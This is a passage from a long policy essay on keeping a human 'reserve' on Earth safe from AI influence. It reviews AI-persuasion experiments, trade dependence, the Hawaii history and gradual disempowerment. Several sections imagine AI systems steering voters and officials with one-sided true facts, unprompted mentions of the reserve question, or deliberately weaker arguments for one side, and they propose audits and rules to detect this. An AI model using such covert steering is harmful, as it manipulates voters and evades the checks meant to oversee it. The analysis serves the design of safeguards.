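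The reserve's courts could make fronts unreliable for AI systems that never joined the promise by refusing to enforce any secret agreement about land and letting the front keep the title. A farmer holding land worth 100 for an AI company could then sell it to a neighbour at any time and keep the money. If the farmer discounts the future at 5% a year, the company would have to pay more than 5 every year indefinitely to make loyalty worth more than the land. The company could easily afford that, but the farmer could still end the arrangement on any day, and the farmer's children would inherit the land without owing the company anything.

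## Limiting persuasion of voters and officials

A promise can forbid AI systems to pay for votes on opening the reserve (letting them enter it or own land there), but they can still argue for opening it. Persuasion is the hardest of the four channels to block because it requires only a conversation, with no machine in the reserve and no contract that a court could refuse to enforce. People will start many of these conversations themselves because they want help.

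Suppose a father asks an AI system about his daughter's kidney disease. The system accurately explains the treatments at the local hospital. It adds that a better treatment exists but would require an AI system to run the equipment on site, which the promise forbids. The father would be furious if he later learned that the system had withheld this information, but it also gives him a strong reason to vote to open the reserve. A rule could not remove the persuasion from this answer without also removing the medical advice. A plain, accurate answer may work just as well as the subtle cues Moravec expected companies to use to steer their customers.

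### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Rational persuasion means giving people reasons that they can examine and reject. Deception is fairly easy to distinguish from it. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) defines deception as successfully claiming that false things are true or that true things are false, and argues that it always circumvents a person's rational decision-making. Few people would object to a promise not to deceive.

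Manipulation is harder to define. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, starts from the idea that manipulation gets people to do something they were not initially inclined to do. Good arguments do that too, so a definition must also distinguish manipulation from good argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), some philosophers think manipulation bypasses reason, some think it is a kind of trickery, and others think it is pressure that falls short of coercion.

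Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of. This definition covers a shop that plays slow music to keep customers browsing. It fits nagging and guilt trips less well, since they are hard to miss but most people would call them manipulative. Defenders can reply that someone who gives in to open nagging has acted on a bad reason rather than been manipulated.

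Robert Noggle's own 1996 account is a version of the trickery view. It sets three ideals: beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters most for the choice. A manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, emotions or attention fall short of these ideals. Nagging is a problem for this account too, because a teenager who nags for a phone isn't tricking anybody.

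A drafter doesn't have to settle the argument about nagging, because the promise can forbid hidden influence, trickery and pressure separately, without a theory of what they have in common. Influence that may be none of these is a more serious problem.

### True facts that lead one way

Suppose a voter asks an AI system whether to vote for opening the reserve. The system could cite forty relevant facts but has room for ten. The ten it picks are all true, and they all favour opening.

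An AI system that persuades a voter with ten accurate statements has not deceived the voter in the ordinary sense. The statements would also pass under the stricter definition in *ASSERT* (2026), which proposes a way to audit AI systems. Because a transcript doesn't reveal intent, *ASSERT* judges deception by comparing the transcript with a set of reference facts. A statement counts as deceptive if it conflicts with those facts or presents something as more settled than they support.

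Whether the influence is hidden depends on what the voter has to notice. The voter knows that an AI system is answering and could ask for the other side, but may not know that the selection of facts is one-sided. Noggle's account seems more promising, since the voter's attention has been drawn to one side of the question. But he judges faults by the influencer's own standards, so a system that sincerely thinks these ten facts are the most important isn't manipulating anyone. Other philosophers use an objective standard instead. Someone then has to decide which facts matter most, and that depends largely on whether opening the reserve is a good idea, which is the question the voters are supposed to decide.

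One defence of the system is that any answer has to leave something out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers the same defence of nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented, with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle a man to bump his rival for a job out of the door. This reply shows that deliberate slanting can be wrong, but it doesn't help an inspector tell deliberate slanting from an honest choice of ten facts.

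A workable promise would therefore ban false statements and limit other persuasion through rules about when AI systems may speak, who starts the conversation and who else is heard. How strict those rules should be depends on how much a conversation can change people's minds.

### Facts, volume and accuracy

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited almost 77,000 British adults to talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

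Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Telling models to appeal to people's moral values was less effective than telling them only to be persuasive. Talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it.

Ten times the computing power increased a model's persuasive effect by only about 1.6 points. Training a model to persuade could increase it more. In one method, a second model predicted which of a dozen possible replies would change the listener's mind most, and the system sent that one. This raised a small open-source model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching one version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o.

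Making the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Across all the conversations, 81% of the models' checkable claims were accurate. When the researchers told the newest version of GPT-4o to use information, its accuracy was 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a system with every advantage they had tested would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5, but that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

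A ban on falsehood probably wouldn't remove much of this effect. In one part of the experiment, the researchers told a model to make up information, and it persuaded people no better than a model with the ordinary instruction to use facts. The false claims seem to be a by-product of saying so much, and a superintelligence could presumably find enough true things to say.

### Voters and personal data

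In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. The participants knew it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). A co-author told Polskie Radio that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and likely Harris voters moved 2.3 points towards Trump. The team repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their national elections in 2025. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports a shift of roughly 10 points in both countries among people who talked to a bot for the candidate they liked less.

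A vote on opening the reserve would look more like another of the team's experiments, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports shifts of at least 10 points in that experiment. Presumably fewer people had a settled view on psychedelics than on Trump, about whom most had made up their minds years earlier. People might be similarly undecided at the first vote on the reserve, but by the fifth they would probably have taken sides.

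Many people mainly fear being persuaded by an AI system that knows them personally. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes ten-minute written debates in which 900 people faced either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, education, job status, ethnicity and politics. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with these details was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time. Without the details, GPT-4 had no clear advantage. Humans who received them did no better than humans who didn't.

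By contrast, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the much larger British experiment, personalisation added less than half a point on average. On this evidence, a ban on using personal data would leave most of the persuasion in place, though it would be worth having for other reasons. However, personalisation might add more when a system has ten years of contact with its listener, as a household's AI doctor might, and none of the systems tested had that.

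### Expert humans and lasting effects

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with elite debaters and professional canvassers. They recruited 56 debaters, four of them world champions, let them choose the issues, paid them to prepare and offered bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved listeners 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than the canvassers did. In a separate test, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. The canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence per listener and the AI by about 21 pence.

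The debaters then practised for eight hours against the system that had beaten them, but they remained 4.1 points behind. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of about 50 words, each sent after a minute and a half, it did no better than the coached debaters. Without these limits, it wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when limited. Listeners could hardly tell which persuaders made more false claims.

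The researchers contacted the listeners again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to a level too small to detect. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. In earlier research, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month in the 2025 British experiments, and about a third in Lin's American one.

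People don't always act on their opinions, and the closest thing to field evidence on whether AI can change what they do comes from petitions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which AI systems asked people to sign real petitions under their own names. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed with the petition, so an AI system could win a close vote by getting people who already support its side to turn out.

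### Why the effect may be smaller in practice

All these researchers paid people to take part. Outside a paid study, most people would leave the conversation long before a chatbot had given them dozens of facts about planning law. Political advertising, which has to compete for attention, shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point on a realistic estimate, according to Vargiu and Nai. Real campaigns also contain rival messages, and people can ignore any of them. Most of the effect found in the experiments also fades within months. A sceptic can therefore reasonably say that the experiments show what AI persuasion does under unusually good conditions.

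The sceptics are probably right about most election campaigns today, but the attention argument is much weaker for a reserve whose residents consult AI systems every day about their health, work and children. The father of the sick girl, for example, will keep reading without being paid. Jacob Teeny, a psychologist who studies persuasion, told Science News that a chatbot answering a question about dinner could mention that the dish is a candidate's favourite. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) describes this sort of influence as quietly embedded in default settings and suggestions, and easy for people to live with.

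Daily contact also changes what decay means. Suppose each conversation moves someone by 5 points, 40% of any effect survives a month, and the person has one such conversation every month. If the effects simply add up, the total just after each conversation approaches

5/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 8.3 points,

and it never again falls below 3.3. The effects may not add up so neatly, since people get bored and have heard the argument before. But decay protects people only if the persuader stops.

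### When every persuader wants the same result

In an ordinary election, chatbots argue on both sides, so much of their effect may cancel out if the two sides are about equally strong. If only the side in favour of opening has AI systems and the other relies on human canvassers, the September results give a rough idea of the imbalance. Straight after the conversation, the effect was 12.9 points for AI and 7.3 for humans, which leaves 5.6 points if opposing effects simply subtract.

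Giving both sides the same AI doesn't fully solve this. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that power could then pass to whoever supplies the systems, since a supplier can decide which positions its models will argue for. A supplier could also, less visibly, make its models argue slightly worse for one side. If the system moves people by 5 points when arguing for opening and by 4 when arguing against, both campaigns may be satisfied with it.

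Competition among AI companies helps with prices because one buyer's gain is another's loss. But the companies may well agree that the reserve should be opened, because each would gain access to land and customers. Even without conspiring, ten advisers who each lean slightly towards opening for their own reasons would together push voters and officials that way, with no adviser arguing against it.

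Their interests need not match, though. A company that already sells medicine to the reserve from outside might lose its monopoly if rivals could build clinics there, so it would have a selfish reason to argue for keeping the reserve closed. Voters looking for a genuine opponent of opening should start with the companies that would lose money from it. They should also consider that the advisers may agree because opening is a good idea.

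### A vote to open the reserve

Suppose 49% of voters would support opening the reserve without any AI campaign. AI systems then talk to 30% of voters, and 5 in every 100 of those switch from no to yes. Support rises by

0.30 × 5 = 1.5 points,

and opposition falls by the same amount, so the margin moves by 3. The proposal passes by 50.5% to 49.5%. In an electorate of 10 million where everyone votes, 150,000 people have changed sides.

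The assumption of 5 in 100 is not extreme. David Rand, a senior author of both the *Science* and the *Nature* papers, says in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that about one in ten participants in Canada and Poland switched their stated vote, as did about one in 25 in the United States. He adds that stating an intention is not the same as voting.

Decay in the persuasive effect makes a large difference to a vote this close. If the conversations took place a month before the vote, halving the effect slightly overstates what would remain, since the British experiments found that less than half did.

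| Campaign | Switchers per 100 reached | Voters reached | Final support |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 49.0% |
| Just before the vote | 5 | 30% | 50.5% |
| Effect halved by decay | 2.5 | 30% | 49.75% |
| Halved, but with twice the reach | 2.5 | 60% | 50.5% |
| Ten months before the vote | 0.7 | 30% | 49.2% |

The proposal fails if the campaign's effect on each person is halved, but passes again if the campaign also reaches twice as many people. A system that can run millions of conversations at once can easily reach more people.

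The campaign could also win without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 60% of each side normally votes, so that out of every 100 people, 29.4 vote yes and 30.6 vote no. If AI systems reach 30% of the supporters and raise their turnout by a little over 8 percentage points, the yes side wins. The petition studies found larger effects, although signing a petition online takes less effort than voting.

A higher threshold would help more than any attempt to measure these effects. If opening the reserve needed 60% of the vote, the same persuasion would fail even if it reached everybody, because it would raise support only from 49% to 54%. But 41% of voters could then keep the reserve closed against the wishes of the rest.

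### Disclosure

The mildest rule would require AI systems to identify themselves. This would barely restrict free speech, but it would also do very little to limit persuasion. Lin's participants were persuaded even though they knew they were talking to an AI, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect. In Salvi's debates, people who thought their opponent was an AI agreed with it more, though that may be because good arguments made them suspect an AI.

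Disclosing an interest may work better. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less able to correct people's misconceptions about economics when they perceived it as politically biased. A notice on the reserve question might therefore read, "The owner of this system would gain if the reserve opened." But ChatGPT was arguing for the consensus among academic economists in that experiment, so a warning about bias can also make people distrust good advice. A patient who has learned to discount the system on politics might discount it on medicine too.

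People would also get used to the notice and stop reading it. Officials could test whether it still works by leaving it off for a small random group for a week. If people in that group changed their minds as often as people who saw the notice, it would be useless.

### Waiting for people to ask

A stricter rule would let AI systems answer questions about opening the reserve but never raise the subject. This would stop mass messaging, which matters because the outcome in the voting example depends heavily on how many voters the systems reach. People could still ask to hear any argument, so they would lose less than under a ban on the topic.

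The rule fails in the kidney case. The father asked about treatment and never mentioned the treaty, yet a good doctor would tell him about the better machine. An exception for medical need would be humane, but it would also permit the most moving argument for opening Earth. I would still include the exception, but limit the answer to the treatment and its availability unless the father asks about a vote, since he can work out the politics himself.

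A system might also steer people more subtly, by mentioning shortages slightly more often than it needs to until they ask what could be done about them. Inspectors could check for this by posing as residents, asking ordinary questions about dinner or bus times, and counting how often the system brings up the reserve. If the rate rose before a vote, they would have good reason to suspect steering. *ASSERT*'s test would catch false claims in those transcripts, but not accurate remarks that were suspiciously out of place.

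The promise could also slow the AI system down by limiting its answers about the vote to 50 words every 90 seconds. This is the only restriction discussed here that has removed an AI system's advantage over debaters in an experiment. It might not be enough against a superintelligence, which could choose its 50 words much better, and residents could keep asking for 50 more. The limit would also make it nearly impossible to explain a complicated treaty carefully, so it suits campaign arguments better than requests for the text of a clause.

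Any of these rules should bind AI systems and leave residents free to say what they like. A resident who wants the reserve opened might ask an AI system to write a speech. Forbidding this would restrict a human campaigner, but allowing it would provide a way around the ban, because the system could supply the words and the resident could start the conversations. A fair compromise is to require AI systems to help both sides equally. Inspectors could ask the same system for the best speech on each side, test both on strangers, and see whether one consistently does better. A consistent difference wouldn't prove that the help was unequal, because one side may have the better case.

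### Deliberation without AI

Voters could also set aside time to discuss the question without AI systems. For instance, a few hundred residents chosen by lot might meet for two weeks without devices, hear human witnesses and publish their reasons before the vote.

The meeting can exclude AI systems, but its members and witnesses will already have talked to them for years. An engineer who testifies about water supply may have learned most of what she knows from one. The organisers could ask the members before and after the meeting where each of their main reasons came from. If nearly everyone arrived with the same few arguments in nearly the same words, that would suggest AI systems had shaped their views before the deliberation began.

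The members would also give up useful help. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, tested an assistant that suggested better ways to phrase messages in heated political conversations. The user's partner rated the conversation more highly, both people became more willing to let opponents speak, and neither side's policy views changed. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* lists other advantages, including explanations suited to each person's level of knowledge and support for dozens of languages. Without this help, a meeting may favour members who are already educated and confident.

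A ban on consulting AI systems before a vote is tolerable for a few hundred volunteers over two weeks, but I don't think it should go further. Applying it to the general public would be much worse, because it would mean policing what people read at home.

### Competing advisers

Another approach is to give voters several AI advisers and let them argue. This restricts free speech the least, since it adds speakers without silencing anyone. It works well against mistakes that differ between advisers, because the others can point them out, but it does nothing about a bias they all share. If ten advisers each overstate the benefits of opening by 5 points, their average is also 5 points too high.

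Voters could test the panel on past proposals whose results they already know, including some where the right advice would have cost the advisers' owners money. If the panel got these wrong but the others right, its advisers would have a shared bias. These tests are less useful if the advisers recognise them.

The panel needs at least one member with no stake in the result. This could be an AI model that residents build themselves and run on computers in the reserve. In the 2025 experiments, a small open-source model became as persuasive as a much larger one after researchers trained it to choose its replies well, so a model built by residents might be a stronger opponent than its size suggests. It is unclear whether it could match a superintelligence, and residents would have to make sure that outside systems had not helped to train it.

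More advisers also give voters more to read. Ten systems producing 300 words a turn would be more than most voters would read, so each system should get a single page, and human editors should check the facts.

### Waiting periods and repeat votes

Since most of the measured effect fades within a year, the promise could require a ten-month wait between AI campaigning and the vote. In the example, that cuts the gain in support from 1.5 points to about 0.2. The promise must also ban the systems from campaigning during the wait, or they will make their case again in the last week.

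Good arguments can fade as quickly as bad ones, so the delay weakens honest advice too. Polls at the start and end of the ten months would test whether the rule was working, but if support stayed high, they couldn't show whether the campaign had continued quietly or people had been persuaded by reasons that lasted. Voters would have no AI advocate for opening during those months, although they should still be able to ask what the treaty says. The delay may also be too long for someone who is seriously ill, such as a child with kidney disease.

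Repeat votes guard against a lucky result. Suppose a proposal to open the reserve has a 10% chance of passing whenever it comes up, and its supporters can bring it back every year. Over 20 years, the chance that it passes at least once is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

If it must pass two years running, the chance over the same period falls to about 16%. Allowing only one vote every ten years has nearly the same effect, with a chance of 19%, and spares people a campaign every year. (These figures treat each vote as independent. If persuasion builds up from one campaign to the next, the chances are higher.)

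Opening the reserve may be irreversible, while a refusal can always be reconsidered, which is a good reason to make opening slower than refusing. The earlier proposal for two votes 15 years apart would do this and give a new generation a say. It would fail if AI systems spent the 15 years persuading people. A steady rise in support with no change in the drawbacks or benefits of opening would be the sign of this. The delay also restricts voters who have thought carefully and want to open the reserve now, and some of them would die waiting.

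### Advice to officials

Influencing a board takes far fewer conversations than influencing an electorate. Suppose each of nine board members has a 40% chance of voting to open a district, and they decide independently. The chance of a majority is then 27%. If private advice raises each member's chance by 5 percentage points, the chance of a majority rises to 38%. The experiments tested members of the public, and experienced officials may be harder to persuade. But officials may also use AI systems for hours every day to summarise reports, draft letters and decide what to read first. A system could influence them without writing a false sentence, for example by always putting the benefits on page one of a summary and the risks in an appendix.

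Officials have weaker grounds than ordinary voters for keeping this advice private, because they are using public power. The promise could require AI systems to advise them on reserve questions only in writing, to set out the best case against each recommendation, and to publish both before the decision. Outsiders could then compare the summaries with the full reports. Officials could no longer think aloud with an AI adviser, which often helps people notice that an idea is foolish, but for a planning decision that lasts 99 years they could probably do some of that thinking with each other.

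## Limiting dependence on outside supply

Officials can hear both sides, decide to refuse an AI company, and still give in because their hospitals depend on its medicine. The economist Albert Hirschman explained how trade creates this kind of pressure in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which examines how states, especially Nazi Germany, used trade to gain power over smaller partners.

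### How trade gives power

Hirschman distinguished two effects of trade. The supply effect is that trade brings a country goods it needs, including goods for fighting a war. The influence effect is the power a country gains from being able to stop trading. Any state that controls its borders can cut off trade with another, but this seldom hurts both sides equally, and the side that would lose less has power over the side that would lose more. The weaker side loses most when it gains a lot from the trade, when finding other partners would be slow and painful, and when influential people make their living from the trade.

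One of his examples was Bulgaria, which in 1938 got 52% of its imports from Germany and sold 59% of its exports there. This trade made up only about 1.1% of Germany's exports and 1.5% of its imports, so stopping it would have hurt Bulgaria far more than Germany.

Suppose a province would lose 40 if trade with its AI supplier ended, while the supplier would lose 1. The province is better off making any concession that sets it back less than 40 than losing the supply. Its officials can work this out, so they may drop a plan the supplier would dislike before the supplier hears of it.

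Good prices can make sellers more dependent on the buyer. Germany often paid Bulgarian farmers more than the world price, and Hirschman thought this tied them more tightly to Germany, since no other buyer would match it. The same would happen on a reserved Earth. Suppose competition raises the price of a unit of food from 1.1 designs to 9. A farmer who could make 1 design instead of growing that food then gains 8 from the sale rather than 0.1, and loses 80 times as much if the buyers leave. A drafter who improves the terms of trade therefore has to do more to limit dependence.

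Historians have questioned how much Germany gained from this trade. *Nazi economic imperialism and the exploitation of the small* (Ritschl 2003) uses archival records of Germany's foreign exchange balances for 1938 to 1940 to show that trade policy alone had only a small effect. That counts against the claim that Germany used trade to exploit its small partners. It counts less against Hirschman's point about influence, because a country can get fair value for its wheat and still be unable to leave the trading relationship. Nobody can say how far trade alone would have moved Bulgaria, because German troops were waiting across the Danube when it joined Germany's alliance in March 1941.

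A lopsided trade pattern also doesn't prove that anyone planned it. In 1925, eight years before Hitler took power, Germany already favoured small trading partners more than Britain or France did, by Hirschman's index. AI systems could end up with similarly lopsided trade simply because their economy outgrew the reserve's. In the earlier example of unequal growth, the outside economy is about a hundred times the size of the reserve's after 20 years. Trade worth a tenth of the reserve's output would then be worth about a thousandth of the outside economy's.

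### Hawaii

In Hawaii two great powers made a territorial promise and kept it for 55 years, and the islands lost their independence anyway.

In February 1843 a British naval captain seized Hawaii without orders from London, and his admiral gave it back in July. On 28 November Britain and France jointly recognised Hawaii, then known to them as the Sandwich Islands, as an independent state. In the English text transcribed in the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa's *Novemaba 28*, they promised "never to take possession" of it, even as a protectorate. The treaty record in the UK Parliament's *Declaration of Great Britain and France* lists no other parties.

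President Tyler told Congress in December 1842 that five-sixths of the ships visiting Hawaii each year were American, and that the United States would be dissatisfied if another power took the islands. A US Congress report lists messages and treaties from 1842 to 1887 in which the United States recognised Hawaiian independence. Recognising a country's independence is a weaker commitment than promising never to end it. One nineteenth-century dispatch in the US State Department's records calls American control of the islands "inevitable" and argues that other powers should accept it if it came about by fair means.

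The promise did not stop France from using force. In August 1849 a French admiral landed men in Honolulu over a list of grievances, wrecked the fort and sailed away without taking possession of anything. When France pressed its demands again in 1851, the king secretly signed a document placing the islands under the United States. Daniel Webster, the Secretary of State, did not want to annex them and told the American representative to return it, according to the history site Images of Old Hawaiʻi.

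American influence in Hawaii grew mainly through farming. An 1850 law let foreigners buy land outright, and some of them planted sugar. Under an 1875 treaty, Hawaiian sugar entered the United States duty-free. In return, Hawaii admitted many American goods duty-free and agreed not to lease a harbour or offer the same trading terms to any other power. Britain had its own 1851 treaty with Hawaii, and letters kept by the US State Department show the two governments arguing over how the American terms fitted with it. Sugar exports rose roughly tenfold in fifteen years, and nearly all went to the United States.

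By then, renewing the treaty mattered more to Hawaii than to the United States. The Senate wanted exclusive use of Pearl Harbor in exchange, which King Kalākaua had been unwilling to give. In July 1887 an armed group, led largely by residents of American and European descent, made him sign a new constitution. It took away most of his power, let American and European residents vote without becoming citizens, and set a property test that kept most Native Hawaiians from voting for the upper house. The king accepted the Pearl Harbor clause that autumn.

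Congress then ended Hawaii's advantage with the tariff of 1890, which let in raw sugar from every country free of duty and paid American growers two cents a pound. This was a change to American tax law, and the United States demanded nothing of Hawaii. Annexation would have made Hawaiian planters eligible for the payment. It is uncertain how much this drove what followed, since several of the largest planters opposed annexation for fear of losing their contract labourers from Asia.

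In January 1893 Queen Liliʻuokalani tried to restore the crown's powers. A committee of residents deposed her the day after 162 American sailors and marines landed. President Cleveland refused to annex the islands and wanted her back on the throne, but the new rulers would not step down. More than 21,000 people signed petitions against annexation in 1897, and an annexation treaty failed in the Senate. In July 1898, during the war with Spain, Congress annexed Hawaii by a joint resolution, which needed only a simple majority in each house.

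The 1843 promise probably did what its makers wanted. Each mainly wanted to keep the other out, and each could see whether the other was complying. But the promise did not include the power with the most trade, and it did not prohibit raids, land purchases, exclusive trade terms or anything foreign residents might do to the constitution.

If the United States had signed a treaty against taking possession of Hawaii, the annexation of 1898 would have been a breach, and that might have stopped it. A ban on entry as well as possession would have prohibited landing the marines. But the sugar treaty and the purchase of plantations would still have been lawful. A promise between foreign governments would not have bound the men who imposed the 1887 constitution, because they lived in Hawaii and some had been born there as its subjects.

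A treaty could leave the same gap if only some AI systems sign it, or if someone builds a new system after the signing. The reserve could close part of that gap by trading only with systems that have joined. It should also refuse any clause that stops it from offering the same terms to a second partner. Agreeing to such a clause was Hawaii's most damaging concession in 1875.

### Being needed

Hawaii's rulers lost their bargaining power when their customers stopped needing them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could happen to people everywhere, even if no AI system ever seeks power.

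The argument starts with why institutions serve people. People control institutions partly through explicit means, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, and partly because institutions can't run without them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP and pay for labour about 60%, so companies need people as customers and workers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, any of whom can refuse. Ideas and customs also need living people to pass them on, so a belief that ruins everyone who holds it tends to die out.

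As AI takes over these roles, the second kind of control disappears and the first becomes harder to use. A strike, for example, fails if the company can run without the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues think the danger would be easy to miss because nobody has ever lived under institutions that could function without people.

They also doubt that one institution would fix a problem in another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government shares out the profits. People would then depend on the government for their income, but it would no longer need their taxes, so the problem would have moved from the economy to the state.

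A reserved Earth has some protection that the world Kulveit and colleagues describe lacks. If no machines may enter, the police officers, nurses and bus drivers are still human. Remote systems could watch cameras and draft orders, but a government that wants to break up a protest still has to find people willing to do it.

A government's dependence on outside money is a bigger worry. Suppose a general strike halves local output. A government that raises 90% of its revenue from local taxes loses 45% of its income and has to listen to the strikers. A government that gets 80% of its revenue from the outside economy loses only 10%. It would lose 80% if the outside payments stopped, so it will be much more afraid of offending whoever pays them than of offending the strikers. The earlier proposal that people should own part of the outside economy would create this dependence if the dividends went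 to governments.

### Evidence from oil states

Political scientists have studied something similar in rentier states, which live on foreign income, usually from oil, rather than taxes. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as a warning. When a state has little need to tax its citizens, they take less part in politics, and the state can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich.

The statistical evidence on whether oil makes countries less democratic is mixed. Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil countries may have differed from the rest before anyone found the oil. They followed individual countries over much longer periods, some from as early as 1800, and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Andersen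 replied that the harm appears only after about 1980, once governments had taken over the oil profits that foreign companies used to keep. If they are right, the harm depends more on who receives the money than on its source.

Norway was already a stable democracy with a working tax system when it found oil in 1969, and it still is. It puts the state's oil revenue in a fund and aims to spend only the expected return. Alaska pays residents a yearly dividend from its own oil fund. In 2016 the governor roughly halved the dividend, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. Unlike Alaskans, who could still vote the governor out, people on a reserved Earth would have no vote over an asteroid mine.

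An oil state also has a stronger hand than the reserve would, because the oil lies under its own territory and customers want it.

One partial remedy is to pay the outside income directly to households and make governments tax it back. Officials would then have to persuade people to hand over the money, as they do now. This would restore some of the link between taxpayers and the state, but it wouldn't reduce the power outside payers would have from being able to cut off the payments.

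Governments might tax AI instead. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use the rentier argument to urge governments to act early, before they lose their reason to look after citizens. They propose a surcharge on tokens, the small units of text that language models process, collected where customers use a model rather than where it runs. A province could therefore tax a system based in space. But the proposal relies on the owners of the computers to count the tokens, and in this case the owners would be outside too. The treasury would also earn more as citizens relied more on AI, which would give the government a financial reason not to limit their dependence.

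### Pensioners and rebels

Pensioners are a counterexample to the claim that people are safe only while others need them. Millions do no paid work, but law and assets protect them, and they still receive dividends from companies and pensions from governments.

The example of pensioners is a good reply to anyone who thinks that people lose everything as soon as they stop being useful. But pensioners also vote in large numbers, and most workers expect to be old one day and have parents who already are. AI systems don't expect to become human, so they lack that shared interest. Assadi argues that they would still protect idle owners because they might become idle themselves, but this argument is untested.

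Pensions are not always safe, either. Greece cut them repeatedly after 2010 because foreign lenders made budget savings a condition of rescue loans. Greek pensioners had legal protection, votes and sympathetic families, but their government depended on loans that the lenders could withhold.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. Every feedback loop in them makes matters worse, and nobody organises to stop it. History suggests that people would resist. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers did the same in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička expects fear of advanced AI to cause upheaval before the technology arrives, and calls this a social singularity. Countries would also diverge, because the European Union, China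 and the United States have very different laws and institutions.

Jedlička is surely right that a long, smooth slide without a fight is unlikely, but the resistance might not work. The writers won limits on AI because the studios still needed writers, while the machine-breakers, whose employers needed them less, had little lasting effect. These cases contradict the picture of a passive public, but they fit Kulveit and colleagues' account of bargaining power quite well.

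Efforts to limit dependence on outside supply would also face political opposition. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose jobs depend on the AI industry and who defend it in politics. Local firms that distribute outside medicine would be likely members, much like the sugar interests in Hawaii.

The point about different countries is the most useful one for a reserve. If some provinces keep their own factories while others import everything, those with factories can supply the rest in an emergency. A treaty that imposed one trading system on the whole Earth would remove that protection.

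### When people leave

A reserve can also lose its people if AI systems offer them a better life elsewhere. Such offers would not break a promise about territory, and the people who accept may be right to leave.

The Marshall Islands is a Pacific state that the United States administered after the Second World War. Since 1986, a Compact of Free Association has let its citizens live, work and study in the United States without a visa. The United States also pays grants, is responsible for the islands' defence and can keep other countries' forces out. The country has fewer people than many towns, and the latest renewal, which Congress approved in 2024, is worth about $2.3 billion to it over 20 years.

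The census counted about 53,200 people in the Marshall Islands in 2011 and about 42,400 in 2021, a fall of 20%. Births exceeded deaths, so emigration explains the decline. Over roughly the same period, the number of people of Marshallese descent in the United States more than doubled from about 22,000, although that figure includes children born in the US. People left for jobs, schools and hospitals, and some worried about rising seas.

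A population that falls by 20% every ten years halves in about 31 years. A reserve's ability to replace outside supply could fall even faster, because the young nurses and engineers it would need tend to leave first. With fewer local engineers, the reserve would import more, which would leave the remaining engineers with less work.

Emigrants can also come to depend on rules that others make. In 1996 the US Congress passed a welfare law that removed most Marshallese migrants from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Congress restored their eligibility only in December 2020, and the Marshallese government had no vote on either decision.

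Forbidding people to leave would be a poor answer, because a right to leave protects them from bad governments and, as Thompson's model showed, from a powerful buyer who would otherwise exploit them. The promise could instead guarantee a right to return and forbid AI systems to pay people to leave. Dividends should be the same wherever the owner lives, so that nobody has to stay or leave to collect them.

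The treaty should also cover the possibility that the AI systems succeed and most people leave Earth. Someone would then eventually suggest that the empty parts no longer needed protecting, so the promise should apply to the territory however few people live there.

### Nineteen days in June

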